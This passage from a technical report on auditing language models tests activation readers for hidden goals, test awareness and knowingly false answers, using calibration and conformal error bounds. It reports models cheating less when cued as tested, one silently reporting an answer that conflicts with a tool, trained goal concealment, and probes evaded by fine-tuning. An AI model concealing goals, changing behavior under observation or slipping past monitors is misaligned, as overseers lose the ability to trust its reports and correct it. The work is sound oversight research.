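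Whether activations contain the relevant information can depend on the token position. In another case, Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the experimenters had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The NLA descriptions mentioned deception and an incorrect result at the token where Claude gave its answer, but not at the tokens before it. A reader given only the earlier activations might have been right to abstain.

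Changing the model version can also invalidate the labels. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment, which its author calls "very tentative", in which two Claude models were given a task that invites cheating, with and without a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior. The line cut cheating from 34% to 7% for Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1. A tester who labeled a model as "suspects a test" when it stopped cheating would get very different labels for the two versions, even though Fable 5.1 may have believed the line and cheated anyway.

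### Matched items for three safety questions

For each question, the tester trains pairs of targets that differ in the property and as little else as possible.

| Question | Target with the property | Twin without it | How to check the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the model hiding a goal? | Pursues a goal and denies having one | Learned from similar chats and the same denials, but has no goal | Measure whether each one acts on the goal |
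| Does the model suspect a test? | Learned that the code "Q7" marks test sessions | Learned that "Q7" marks sessions with real customers | Ask each one, in a separate session, what "Q7" means |
| Does the model know that its answer is false? | Knows the right answer but learned to give a wrong one | Learned the wrong answer as a fact | Ask each one in a setting where it has no reason to lie |

Both targets then process the same text, including a reply that the tester wrote in advance. As in the missing-information test with identical words, any difference between the reader's answers must come from the targets' internal states. In the second row, for example, both targets receive "Session Q7. Please book me a flight", but only one has information suggesting that this is a test.

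The third row separates lying from being mistaken, a distinction a reader must make for its answer to be useful. Karvonen and colleagues tried a simpler version. They had Qwen3-8B describe the film *Her* and found three errors among 14 details. Their oracle flagged three statements as low-confidence, two of which were errors. Asking Qwen itself about its accuracy worked about as well. One example shows little about oracles in general, and this one doesn't show whether Qwen internally represented its errors as false.

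A twin without the property is an absent-information item only for some questions. If the question is "Which goal is this model hiding?", the twin has no hidden goal, so any goal given as an answer is false. But if the question is "Does the model know that its answer is false?", the correct reply for the mistaken twin is "no", and its activations may contain evidence for that.

The tester can make an item where neither "yes" nor "no" has support by fine-tuning only the layers after the one the reader uses. Suppose the reader uses layer 18 of a 36-layer model, and the tester adds the hidden goal by changing only layers 19 to 36. For the same text, the layer 18 activations are then identical with and without the goal, so the reader can't tell the two models apart. "Unknown" is justified for both models, even though "no hidden goal" would be correct for the one without the goal.

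### Test awareness has no true labels

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the NLA's readings of test awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 using three manipulations that should raise or lower that awareness. For each transcript, the NLA described the activations at 50 random tokens of Claude's responses. They flagged a transcript if a grading model found test awareness in any of its 50 descriptions. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grading model on 97% of them.

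| Manipulation | Result |
|---|---|
| Compare evaluations with ordinary use | More than 5% of transcripts flagged on 10 of 16 evaluations, compared with 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts |
| Add or subtract a direction linked to being tested | More flags when adding it and fewer when subtracting it, on all six evaluations |
| Rewrite prompts to look more realistic | As many flags or fewer on all 11 evaluations, with several differences small enough to be noise |

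On seven of the ten evaluations in the first row, Claude never said that it suspected a test, so the NLA added something that the transcript didn't state. Other explanations are still possible. Rewriting a prompt changes its text, and evaluations also differ in text from ordinary chats, so an NLA that recovers the text and recognizes an exam question would produce the same pattern. When the experimenters added a direction, they added it at every layer, including the one the NLA reads, so the NLA may have described the added vector instead of a change in Claude's belief. Pairs like the "Q7" targets would avoid both problems.

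The researchers say these readings are not calibrated, so flagging 20% of transcripts doesn't mean that Claude believes it is being tested 20% of the time. They also call the any-of-50 rule arbitrary and recommend using the readings only to compare conditions.

Both of the flagged coding transcripts were conversations about designing evaluations, so the absent items for this question should include many texts that discuss testing but give no sign that the target itself is being tested. Random chats will contain few such texts, so using them alone will make the reader look better than it is. The flag rate is also uncertain, since 2 of 50 transcripts gives a 95% interval of 0.5% to 14%.

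The any-of-50 rule can miss a belief that appears only briefly in a long agent transcript. If 20 of 3,000 tokens reveal awareness, 50 random tokens include at least one of them just 28% of the time. This seems to have happened in a test where Claude could blackmail an engineer. Claude voiced suspicion of a test more often than the NLA detected it, because the remark took up only a small part of a long response. Reading more tokens makes a miss less likely but creates more false alarms. If false alarms were independent, a rate of 4% with 50 tokens would become 34% with 500. Auditors also can't read every token of a very long transcript, since the NLA becomes impractical above about ten thousand tokens.

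Newer measurements of evaluation awareness disagree widely, partly because they define it differently. The UK AI Security Institute found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2 gave a figure of 43%, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models (cheema, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, 2026).

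Anthropic's figure counts only transcripts that score at least 6 out of 10, which requires a link between the awareness and something the model chose to do. A transcript scores 5 or less if the model suspects a test but behaves as usual. So a tester can't use the remaining 57% as examples where the suspicion is absent, because many of them may contain it.

AISI's figure raises the opposite problem. If the tester labeled 300 of these evaluation transcripts by the model's own remarks, only about 12 would be absent items. Even if the reader gave no false answers on those 12, its true false answer rate could be as high as 22%. A reader that always replied "yes, it suspects a test" would be right on 96% of the transcripts.

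"Suspects a test" may also cover more than one question. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in safety evaluations and in similar production situations. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the correct objective of the evaluation and telling it an incorrect one moved success rates substantially in opposite directions. A tester should therefore build separate items for whether a model suspects a test and for what it thinks the test measures.

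### Fixing the threshold before the test

The tester uses the calibration set to choose the threshold, wordings, layer, token positions and rules for scoring replies, and records these choices before looking at any result from the changed conditions. Otherwise the test measures how well the tester can adapt the reader to known answers, which an auditor can't do without having the answers.

Karvonen and colleagues wrote two questions for each of their secret-keeping tests, picked the better one on a separate validation set, and reported its results. This is a fair way to measure what an oracle can do, but an auditor looking for an unknown goal has no validation set. The researchers make the same point about choosing tokens.

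Picking the best wording by its results on the test items is worse. Suppose a reader gives false answers to 2% of absent items under each of five wordings, and the tester tries each wording on 100 different items. There is a 51% chance that at least one wording produces no false answers, in which case a tester who reports only that wording will report a false-answer rate of 0% instead of 2%.

If the fixed threshold fails, the AUROC in the changed condition helps explain why. An unchanged AUROC suggests that the scores have shifted together, so a new threshold could repair the reader. A lower AUROC means that the scores separate good answers from bad ones less well, and no threshold will restore the old performance. The tester should check any repair on new targets.

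### A worked test: is the model hiding a goal?

Suppose a developer has built an activation reader for Qwen3-8B that either answers the question "Which goal, if any, is this model hiding?" or abstains. The developer tuned its abstention threshold on short chats with models that hide harmless goals.

The tester trains 100 copies of Qwen3-8B, each of which pursues a different goal and denies it. The tester also trains a clean twin of each copy on the same conversations, but replaces every passage that serves the goal with an ordinary one. The twin's training keeps the denials, which are true for the twin. Another 200 clean copies learn harmless tasks, such as writing in a regional dialect, for a total of 300 clean targets. The reader gets one item per target in each condition.

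| Condition | Clean targets | Targets with a hidden goal | New copies to train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 300 | 100 | 400 |
| Reworded question | Same 300 | Same 100 | 0 |
| Goals about avoiding oversight | Same 300, reading text about oversight | 100 new | 100 |
| Different token position | Same 300 | Same 100 | 0 |
| Different layer | Same 300 | Same 100 | 0 |
| Different training recipe | 300 new | 100 new | 400 |
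| New model version | 300 new | 100 new | 400 |
| Long agent transcript | Same 300 | Same 100 | 0 |
| New version, long transcript and reworded question together | The 300 of the new version | The 100 of the new version | 0 |

This makes 18 cells, 3,600 replies and 1,300 fine-tuned copies. Training takes about 2,600 GPU hours if each copy needs about two, as the secret-word models did. Using 100 clean targets instead of 300 for the new recipe and the new version would cut training to about 1,800 GPU hours, but getting no false answers in those cells would then only show that the false answer rate is below 3%.

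The scoring rules have to cover a reply that is neither a goal nor "unknown".

| Reply | Target with a hidden goal | Clean target |
|---|---|---|
| Names the right goal | Right | – |
| Names another goal | Wrong | False answer |
| "This model has no hidden goal" | Wrong, and the most dangerous error in an audit | Not a false answer, but counted separately |
| "Unknown" | Over-abstention if the reader would otherwise have named the right goal | Correct abstention |

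To measure over-abstention, the tester reruns the reader with the threshold off and counts the correct answers that the threshold had withheld. If the reader was trained to say "unknown", the tester compares it with the same reader before that training.

Suppose the reader never claims outright that there is no goal, and four of the conditions give these results:

| Condition | False answers on 300 clean targets | 95% upper bound | Answer rate on 100 targets with a goal | Selective error on those targets | Over-abstention |
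|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 1.0% | 42% | 2 of 42 (5%) | 20 of 60 (33%) |
| Reworded question | 2 (0.7%) | 2.1% | 39% | 3 of 39 (8%) | 22 of 58 (38%) |
| Long agent transcript | 0 | 1.0% | 5% | 0 of 5 | 45 of 50 (90%) |
| New model version | 24 (8%) | 11% | 47% | 9 of 47 (19%) | 17 of 55 (31%) |

Nearly all of the 26 false answers in the four clean cells come from the new model version, so the pooled rate of 2.2% (26 of 1,200) understates the false-answer rate for that version. If 5% of the new models in an audit had a hidden goal, about 81% of the goals the reader named would be false.

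On long transcripts the reader gives no false answers, but only because it abstains on almost everything. It could have named the right goal for 50 of the 100 targets but abstained on 45 of those. A developer might fix this by lowering the threshold for long transcripts, but the same change would make the reader even worse on the new version. The two false answers after rewording are too few to distinguish from chance.

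Each upper bound holds with 95% confidence only for its own cell. To have the bounds for all nine clean cells hold at once with 95% confidence, the tester can divide the 5% chance of error by nine, as when testing several cut-offs. With no false answers in 300 items, the bound is then 1.7% instead of 1.0%.

### Why 300 prompts from three targets do not count as 300

The bound of 1.0% after no false answers in 300 items comes from the same binomial formula as the bound on selective error. The formula assumes that items are independent, but replies about the same target are not independent because the same fine-tuning affects all of the target's activations.

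Suppose the reader invents a goal on every prompt for 30% of clean targets and abstains correctly on the other 70%. If a tester picks three clean targets at random and sends each 100 prompts, there is a 34% chance ($0.7^3$) that the reader abstains correctly on all three. In that case, the tester sees no false answers in 300 prompts and reports a rate below 1%, although the true rate is 30%. With 300 targets and one prompt each, the chance of seeing no false answers would be practically zero.

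Real replies fall somewhere between full dependence and independence. Survey statisticians use an approximate formula for the effective number of items:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

Here $m$ is the number of prompts per target, and $\rho$ measures how similar the results for one target are to each other, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical).

| Similarity within a target ($\rho$) | Effective number of items from 3 targets × 100 prompts | Approximate upper bound after no false answers |
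|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 0.01 | 151 | 2.0% |
| 0.1 | 28 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 6 | 40% |
| 1 | 3 | 63% |

Even a small similarity matters when each target supplies many prompts. If a test produces no false answers, the tester can't estimate $\rho$ from it, because every result is the same. The safe choice is to count each target once, which gives the bottom row.

The targets also have to differ in relevant ways. Training 300 copies on the same data with different random seeds would probably produce 300 similar models. Even if the data differed, 300 copies made with one recipe would still test the reader on only one recipe. The worked test therefore has separate cells for a new recipe and a new model version, though one extra recipe still can't show how the reader would do on recipes in general.

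More prompts per target are still useful for measuring how often a whole audit raises a false alarm. An auditor may ask 50 questions about a model and investigate it if any reply names a goal. The false-alarm rate is then the share of clean targets with at least one false answer in 50, which can be much higher than the rate per question. To measure it, the tester needs to ask 50 questions about each of many clean targets.

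### Do trained-in secrets stand in for natural ones?

Every matched pair in this procedure relies on a property deliberately trained into a model. The main argument for using such models is that the tester knows the correct answer. Without them, nobody could tell whether a reader's report of a hidden goal is correct.

Researchers have also tried to make these tests less artificial. Karvonen and colleagues tested three kinds of secret: a word, the user's gender, and an encoded instruction that the model follows without revealing it. They cite a finding by Julian Minder and colleagues that narrow fine-tuning leaves easily readable traces in the activations. For this reason, the models hiding a word or a gender were trained on data that was 90% ordinary chat. The oracles still recovered secrets of all three kinds.

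The Haiku model with the hidden objective is closer to a real case. It first learned from invented documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, and was then trained to act on 47 of them and conceal this. AI agents equipped with an NLA could find the cause of its behavior without access to its training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. However, the researchers initialized that NLA from the same fine-tuned model, so the result doesn't test how well an NLA works on an unfamiliar target. Elsewhere, they report good transfer between fine-tuned versions but add that they "did not study this carefully".

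The main argument against artificial targets is that real training changes a model in many ways at once. Karvonen and colleagues describe their own benchmarks as simplified and narrow for this reason. A goal that emerges in training may also have no simple description, unlike a hidden word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that a model may be unable to put some of its internal information into words at all, such as the trigger of an implanted backdoor.

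Making a target model more natural can also weaken the property it is supposed to have. Karvonen and colleagues trained six models to give bad financial, medical or sports advice, and mixed in 50% ordinary chat to avoid obvious traces. Training on such advice can also make a model misaligned on unrelated topics, but with the chat data only one of the six showed this to a significant degree, in 18% of its answers. A reader that reports no broader misalignment in the other five may therefore be correct.

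On balance, a failure on artificial targets is more informative than a success. If trained-in goals are easier to read than natural ones, a reader that misses them will probably miss natural goals too, but one that finds them may still fail in an audit. Tests on clean twins may also underestimate how often a reader gives false answers on a production model, because a production model has many harmless habits that the reader could mistake for a hidden goal, while a twin differs from the original model in one small way.

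A tester can partly measure this gap by training targets on the same goals with 0%, 50% and 90% ordinary chat in the training data. If the answer rate falls steeply as the share of chat grows, success on the easiest targets is weak evidence of success in an audit. The comparison is valid only if the tester confirms that the target still pursues its goal at each level.

A second source of test items is natural properties that somebody later confirms. For example, Claude's fixation on users' supposed native languages was later traced to malformed training data. Developers could collect such cases and run the reader on them with the threshold already fixed. Twenty cases would be too few for a tight bound, because zero errors in 20 still allows an error rate as high as 14%, but they would be enough to reveal a large difference between trained-in and natural properties.

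## Keeping an error bound when deployment differs from calibration

Suppose a developer tunes an agreement cut-off on 1,000 targets that each hide a different word. The reader answers for 200 of them and gets 10 wrong, which shows with 95% confidence that its selective error is below 9%. An auditor then uses the same cut-off to ask about the hidden goals of 1,000 other models. The reader answers for 250 of them and gets 100 wrong, or 40%. Many of the wrong answers are the stock phrase "to be helpful", repeated in all ten samples, so even the strictest cut-off would not exclude them.

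The bound was valid only for new targets exchangeable with the secret-word targets. The repairs available to the auditor depend on whether the change between calibration and deployment affects how often each kind of input occurs, what a given activation implies about the answer, or the reader's settings.

Ordinary language models fail in similar ways. In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested models that choose from a list of options and abstain when unsure. They set each abstention rule for an error rate of at most 10%, then changed the topic, the frequency of the classes or the list of options. They ran 27 tests per model, covering nine changed conditions for each of three training runs.

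| Abstention rule | Qwen3-0.6B: tests over 10%, average error | Qwen3-4B: tests over 10%, average error |
|---|---|---|
| Answer if the conformal set has one option | 14 of 27, 24.5% | 9 of 27, 12.1% |
| Cut-off on the highest probability | 15 of 27, 16.0% | 5 of 27, 7.7% |
| Cut-off on a learned uncertainty score | 5 of 27, 6.4% | 3 of 27, 4.8% |

The conformal sets guarantee how often a set contains the correct option, not how often the reader is wrong when it answers, so some error above the bound is expected even without a shift. The learned score probably did better because it also uses the number of options and the gap between the top two. But a better score can help only to a limited extent, because on two tasks with 20 and 77 options, the smaller model got 30% to 60% of even its most confident 5% of choices wrong.

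### Weighting the calibration items

Covariate shift is the easiest change to repair. Some inputs become more common, but the relationship between each input and its answer stays the same. Suppose a calibration set contains 90 short chats and 10 long transcripts, all from different targets. At the chosen threshold, the conformal set misses the true label for 5% of short chats and 55% of long transcripts, or 10% overall. If half of the inputs in the audit are long transcripts, the miss rate rises to 30%.

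Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, correct for this by giving more weight to calibration items that resemble the new inputs. The weight of an input $x$ is the density ratio

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{audit}}(x)}{p_{\text{calibration}}(x)},$$

which is 5 for an input that is five times as common in the audit. For a new item $x$, each calibration item $x_i$ gets the share

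$$p_i = \frac{w(x_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} w(x_j) + w(x)},$$

and the new item keeps the remainder, $w(x)$ divided by the same total. The threshold is the lowest score at which the calibration items at or below it have a combined share of at least $1-\alpha$. If all the calibration items together fall short of that, the set has to contain every label. With equal weights, this is ordinary split conformal prediction. With correct weights, set coverage is again at least $1-\alpha$.

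Uneven weights make the calibration set behave like a smaller one. A common estimate of its effective size is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w(x_i)\right)^2}{\sum_i w(x_i)^2}.$$

| Long transcripts in the audit | Weight of a short chat | Weight of a long transcript | Effective size of the 100 items | Share kept by a new long transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 1 | 100 | 1.0% |
| 50% | 0.56 | 5 | 36 | 4.8% |
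| 90% | 0.11 | 9 | 12 | 8.3% |
| 100% | 0 | 10 | 10 | 9.1% |

With $\alpha = 5\%$, the reader has to abstain on every long transcript in the last two rows, because the calibration items' shares add up to less than 95%.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on measurements of noise from aircraft wings, with five input variables. Without a shift, ordinary conformal intervals covered 90.2% of the true values. An artificial shift reduced this to 82.2%, and weighting restored it to 90.8%. After weighting, coverage varied more between runs, by about as much as expected from the smaller effective sample size.

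*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that weights can also correct for label shift, where the answers change in frequency but the inputs for each answer look the same. An auditor rarely knows what share of models have a secret, so a separate threshold for each class is more practical.

### Why the weights are hard to estimate for activations

The auditor usually has to estimate the density ratio. Tibshirani and colleagues do this by training a classifier to tell calibration inputs from new ones, which requires no labels for the answers. If the classifier gives an input the probability $\hat p$ of being new, its weight is $\hat p/(1-\hat p)$, up to a constant that cancels out.

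An activation has thousands of dimensions, so a classifier can often separate calibration items from new ones completely. Bersia and Gaintseva's probes completely separated the original chat model from its fine-tuned copies. When this happens, $\hat p$ is close to 0 for every calibration item and close to 1 for every new one. Even with only five variables, one type of classifier sometimes gave a probability of exactly 1, which makes the weight infinite. Tibshirani and colleagues therefore limited $\hat p$ to between 0.01 and 0.99. But if 100 calibration items are at the lower limit and the new item is at the upper one, the new item still has 99% of the total weight, and the reader abstains on everything.

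If the calibration targets never produce activations like those in the audit, a better classifier can't make reweighting work, because there are no similar calibration examples to give more weight.

Sometimes a single variable explains the shift. If only transcript length has changed, and activations from transcripts of a given length look the same as before, the auditor can compute the weights from length alone, as in the table.

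Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, compress each prompt into 384 numbers that represent its meaning and estimate the weights from these numbers. They also replace the new item's weight with the largest calibration weight, so that one extreme ratio can't force the set to contain every label. They calibrated 16 language models on one exam subject and tested them on another, for all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects. With ordinary conformal prediction, every model's coverage fell well below the 90% target on some pairs. The new method raised every model's median coverage and made the sets only modestly larger. It needs a batch of unlabelled prompts from the new subject. Its guarantee is also weaker, because coverage can fall short of the target by an amount that depends on how much the scores have changed.

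In the secret-word game, the auditor would have to compress the activations rather than the prompt. Every target receives the same message, so a summary of the text would be identical for familiar and unfamiliar targets. The compressed activations would have to keep the differences that affect the reader's errors.

### When the same activation means something else

Weighting also fails if the same activation no longer implies the same answer. Suppose 90% of calibration targets with a high value along some direction suspect a test. After fine-tuning, the model represents this suspicion along a different direction, and only 30% of targets with a high value along the old one suspect a test. Calibration items with a high value now have misleading labels, and no choice of weights corrects them.

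Studies of probes provide evidence that this happens. According to *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026), fine-tuning usually preserves the distinction that a probe detects but changes the direction that encodes it. Old probes lose accuracy, and retraining them on the updated model recovers most of the loss. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes an extreme case, where fine-tuning moved harmful activations across a fixed probe's boundary until the probe flagged none of them. A new probe could still have separated harmful activations from harmless ones.

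Activation readers may be less fragile. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that NLAs work on lightly fine-tuned copies of their original model without retraining, and that reconstruction gets noticeably worse only for the largest model. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, an unchanged NLA named the secret word of the fine-tuned copy it was reading at 14% to 27% of positions, and a different copy's word at no more than 2.8%. A reader can therefore still be useful after the model is updated, but these results don't show that its old threshold still meets the same error limit.

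Dingeto found a possible way to repair old probes without labels. The method runs the same texts through the old and new versions of a model and fits a linear map, with an offset, from the new activations to the old ones. This restored the probes' accuracy in all nine cases tested. But if a hidden goal adds the same vector to all of the new model's activations, the map will subtract that vector as if it were drift, which could remove the evidence an auditor is looking for.

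*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) compares activations with a fixed set of reference examples instead of using their raw values. Probes built on these comparisons lost 0.1 to 1.2 points on average after the tested updates to Qwen2.5-7B. Ordinary probes clearly deteriorated after the model learned to refuse more requests, but not after quantization alone, which stores the model's numbers less precisely.

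Quantization can still invalidate a conformal threshold. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, tested eight small models at three levels of precision and four temperatures, changing only these settings between calibration and use. On MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, coverage was 90.2% when calibration and use shared the same low-temperature setting. Calibrating at the other eleven settings instead gave 63.9% coverage on average, and the worst calibration setting for each model gave an average of 50.8%.

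Restoring the error bound is easy if the auditor knows the deployment settings, because the labels stay the same and only the calibration runs need repeating. If the settings are unknown, the auditor can compute a threshold for each possible combination and use the largest. Coverage then meets the target for every combination the auditor included, but the prediction sets are larger and the reader abstains more often.

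### How much coverage can be lost

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, bound the loss without assuming any particular kind of shift. The tester gives each calibration item a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1 before seeing the data, with higher weights for items that should resemble the new one. Then

$$\text{set coverage} \ge 1-\alpha-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{w_i}{w_1+\dots+w_n+1}\,d_i.$$

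Here $d_i$ is the total variation distance between the distributions of the scores before and after item $i$ and the new item swap places. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If the items are independent, $d_i \le 2t_i - t_i^2$, where $t_i$ is the total variation distance between the score distributions of item $i$ and the new item.

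Suppose the tester has 99 targets from an old model version, with $t = 0.3$, and 20 from a newer one, with $t = 0.05$. With $\alpha = 10\%$, the bound depends heavily on how much weight the old targets get.

| Weight of each old target | Largest possible loss | Guaranteed set coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44 points | 46% |
| 0.1 | 23 points | 67% |
| 0 | 9 points | 81% |

The bound is loose. In the last row, all 20 remaining targets come from one distribution, so the loss is at most 5 points by the definition of the distance. Still, the table shows that a few relevant targets can be more useful than many outdated ones. Setting every weight to zero would remove the loss, but the set would then contain every label.

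An auditor can't calculate this loss without knowing $t$, and estimating $t$ takes labelled items from the new model. With enough of those items, recalibrating would be simpler. The bound is most useful for gradual changes, such as a series of small updates, where the auditor can reasonably give older targets lower weights. If the items are exchangeable, these fixed weights don't reduce coverage.

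### Guarantees for groups instead of individual cases

An auditor deciding about one model wants a guarantee for that model, not an average across models. With a set coverage of 90%, a reader can miss the truth for every model from one developer if those models make up less than 10% of the targets.

Conformal methods can't provide the stronger guarantee of coverage at each individual input. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) reviews a proof that, for numerical answers, any method with $1-\alpha$ coverage at essentially every input, for every possible distribution, must produce intervals that are infinitely long on average. This is because the calibration data can't rule out an unusual answer at an input they don't contain. By the same reasoning, a method that returns a set of labels would have to include each label, plausible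 or not, with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

A weaker goal is to bound the miss rate in every possible group that makes up at least a share $\delta$ of the population. The obvious way is to lower the overall miss rate to $\alpha\delta$. Even if every miss then fell in one such group, that group's miss rate would be at most $\alpha$. For a 10% miss rate in any group with at least 5% of the models, the overall rate has to be 0.5%, which requires at least 199 independent targets and produces very large sets. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do substantially better.

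The tester can guarantee an error bound for each group chosen in advance by calibrating a threshold on each one separately. An item that belongs to several groups gets the largest of their thresholds. The auditor must be able to recognize the groups, which could be defined by layer, question type, transcript length or model version. Limiting the false answer rate to 1% takes at least 99 empty targets in each group, or 594 for six separate groups.

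Some natural groups are too broad. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) found that a single probe for all kinds of deception raised the AUC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each kind raised it by 0.108. The best probes were chosen after seeing the results, so the larger gain shows what is possible when the kind of deception is known. A threshold for "questions about deception" could therefore work well for one kind and badly for another.

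Saeed and colleagues state that no guarantee is possible for a group missing from the calibration set. The safest rule in their tests applied the stricter of two thresholds to every input, one calculated on familiar tasks and the other on deliberately different ones. With their full risk score, this rule exceeded the 10% limit in 3 of 27 tests for one model and 2 of 27 for the other, compared with 4 and 6 for their main method. It also lowered the answer rate on Qwen3-4B from 60.1% to 52.7%. They found the rule while analysing the results, so it needs a fresh test.

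### Adjusting the threshold during an audit

If the true answer becomes known after each prediction, the system can correct itself. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, update the miss rate used to set the threshold after every item:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t),$$

where $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 if the set missed the true answer and 0 otherwise. With a target of $\alpha = 10\%$ and a step size of $\gamma = 0.005$, each miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.45 percentage points, which makes the next set larger. Each success raises it by 0.05 points.

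After $T$ items, the average miss rate differs from the target by at most

$$\frac{\max\{\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1\}+\gamma}{T\gamma},$$

however the data change. Starting from $\alpha_1 = 10\%$, this is $181/T$, so bringing the limit down to 10 percentage points takes 1,810 items. For an audit of 100 models, the limit is above 100% and says nothing. A step size of 0.1 would reduce it to 10 points for 100 models, but a single miss would then lower $\alpha_t$ from 10% to 1%, and the reader might abstain on most of the models that follow.

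Gibbs and Candès predicted how much share prices would fluctuate and observed the true value each day. An auditor rarely gets such feedback. If the auditor investigates only the replies that name a goal, they never learn how often "no hidden goal" was wrong. Adding models with planted goals to the queue would provide some feedback, but it would correct the threshold only for goals like the planted ones.

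An auditor can watch for signs of change without labels. Saeed and colleagues compared each answer's frequency in blocks of 50 predictions with its earlier frequency, and detected 95% to 99% of the changes in class frequency that other detectors missed. If an activation reader suddenly answered "book" more often, that would be a reason to recalibrate it, though it wouldn't show how many answers were wrong.

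### Abstaining on unfamiliar activations

When no correction is available, the reader can abstain on activations unlike those in the calibration set. A simple version measures the distance from a new activation to its nearest neighbors in a reference set, and abstains if that distance is larger than it is for 95% of ordinary activations. The tester must apply the same filter to the calibration items before setting the confidence threshold, because the filter changes which items remain.

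This limits the reader's refusals of ordinary activations to about 5%, but it doesn't limit errors on the activations that pass. In Saeed and colleagues' tests, a score based only on distance ranked wrong answers above right ones 54% of the time for one model and 50% for the other, where chance is 50%. Some unfamiliar inputs were easy, and the models gave confident wrong answers to some familiar-looking ones. Using distance to assign a stricter threshold didn't change how many tests exceeded the 10% limit.

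One of their tests closely resembles a question whose answer is absent. They removed the correct option from the list, so every remaining option was wrong. The distance depended only on the input text, which had not changed, so these items looked as familiar as before. The full system abstained on only about 40% of them. An activation reader with a distance filter could fail in the same way on a clean twin of a familiar model.

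The filter also tends to refuse the cases that matter most in an audit. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 models have a hidden goal, and that the filter refuses 60% of those models and 5% of the others. It refuses about 78 models, 30 of which have a hidden goal. An auditor who records these refusals as "nothing found" misses more than half of the models with a hidden goal. About 38% of the refused models have a hidden goal, compared with 5% of all the models. The reader should therefore report "unfamiliar activation" separately from "unknown", so that the auditor can investigate the refused models first.

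### What each remedy still guarantees

| Type of shift | Remedy | Data needed | What is still guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known groups become more or less common | Weight the calibration items by group, or set a threshold for each group | Labelled targets from every group; weighting also needs the new group shares | Set coverage for the new mix, or within each group |
| Activations change, but each still implies the same answer | Weight by estimated density ratios | Unlabelled activations from the audit that overlap with the calibration set | Set coverage if the weights are correct; only approximate if they are estimates |
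| The share of empty targets changes | Set a separate threshold for "no secret" | Enough independent empty targets | The limit on the false answer rate |
| The reader's settings change | Repeat the calibration runs, or use the largest threshold | The same labelled items under each possible setting | Set coverage for every setting tested |
| Fine-tuning changes what an activation implies | Recalibrate on the new kind of target | New labelled targets | Set coverage for targets like the new ones |
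| The target changes gradually | Give older items lower weights | Recent labelled targets | Set coverage minus a loss that the auditor usually can't calculate |
| Unpredictable change with constant feedback | Adjust the threshold after every item | The true answer after every prediction | The average miss rate over a long sequence |
| Activations unlike any in the calibration set | Abstain and investigate | Reference activations; no labels | A limit on refusals of ordinary activations, but none on errors |
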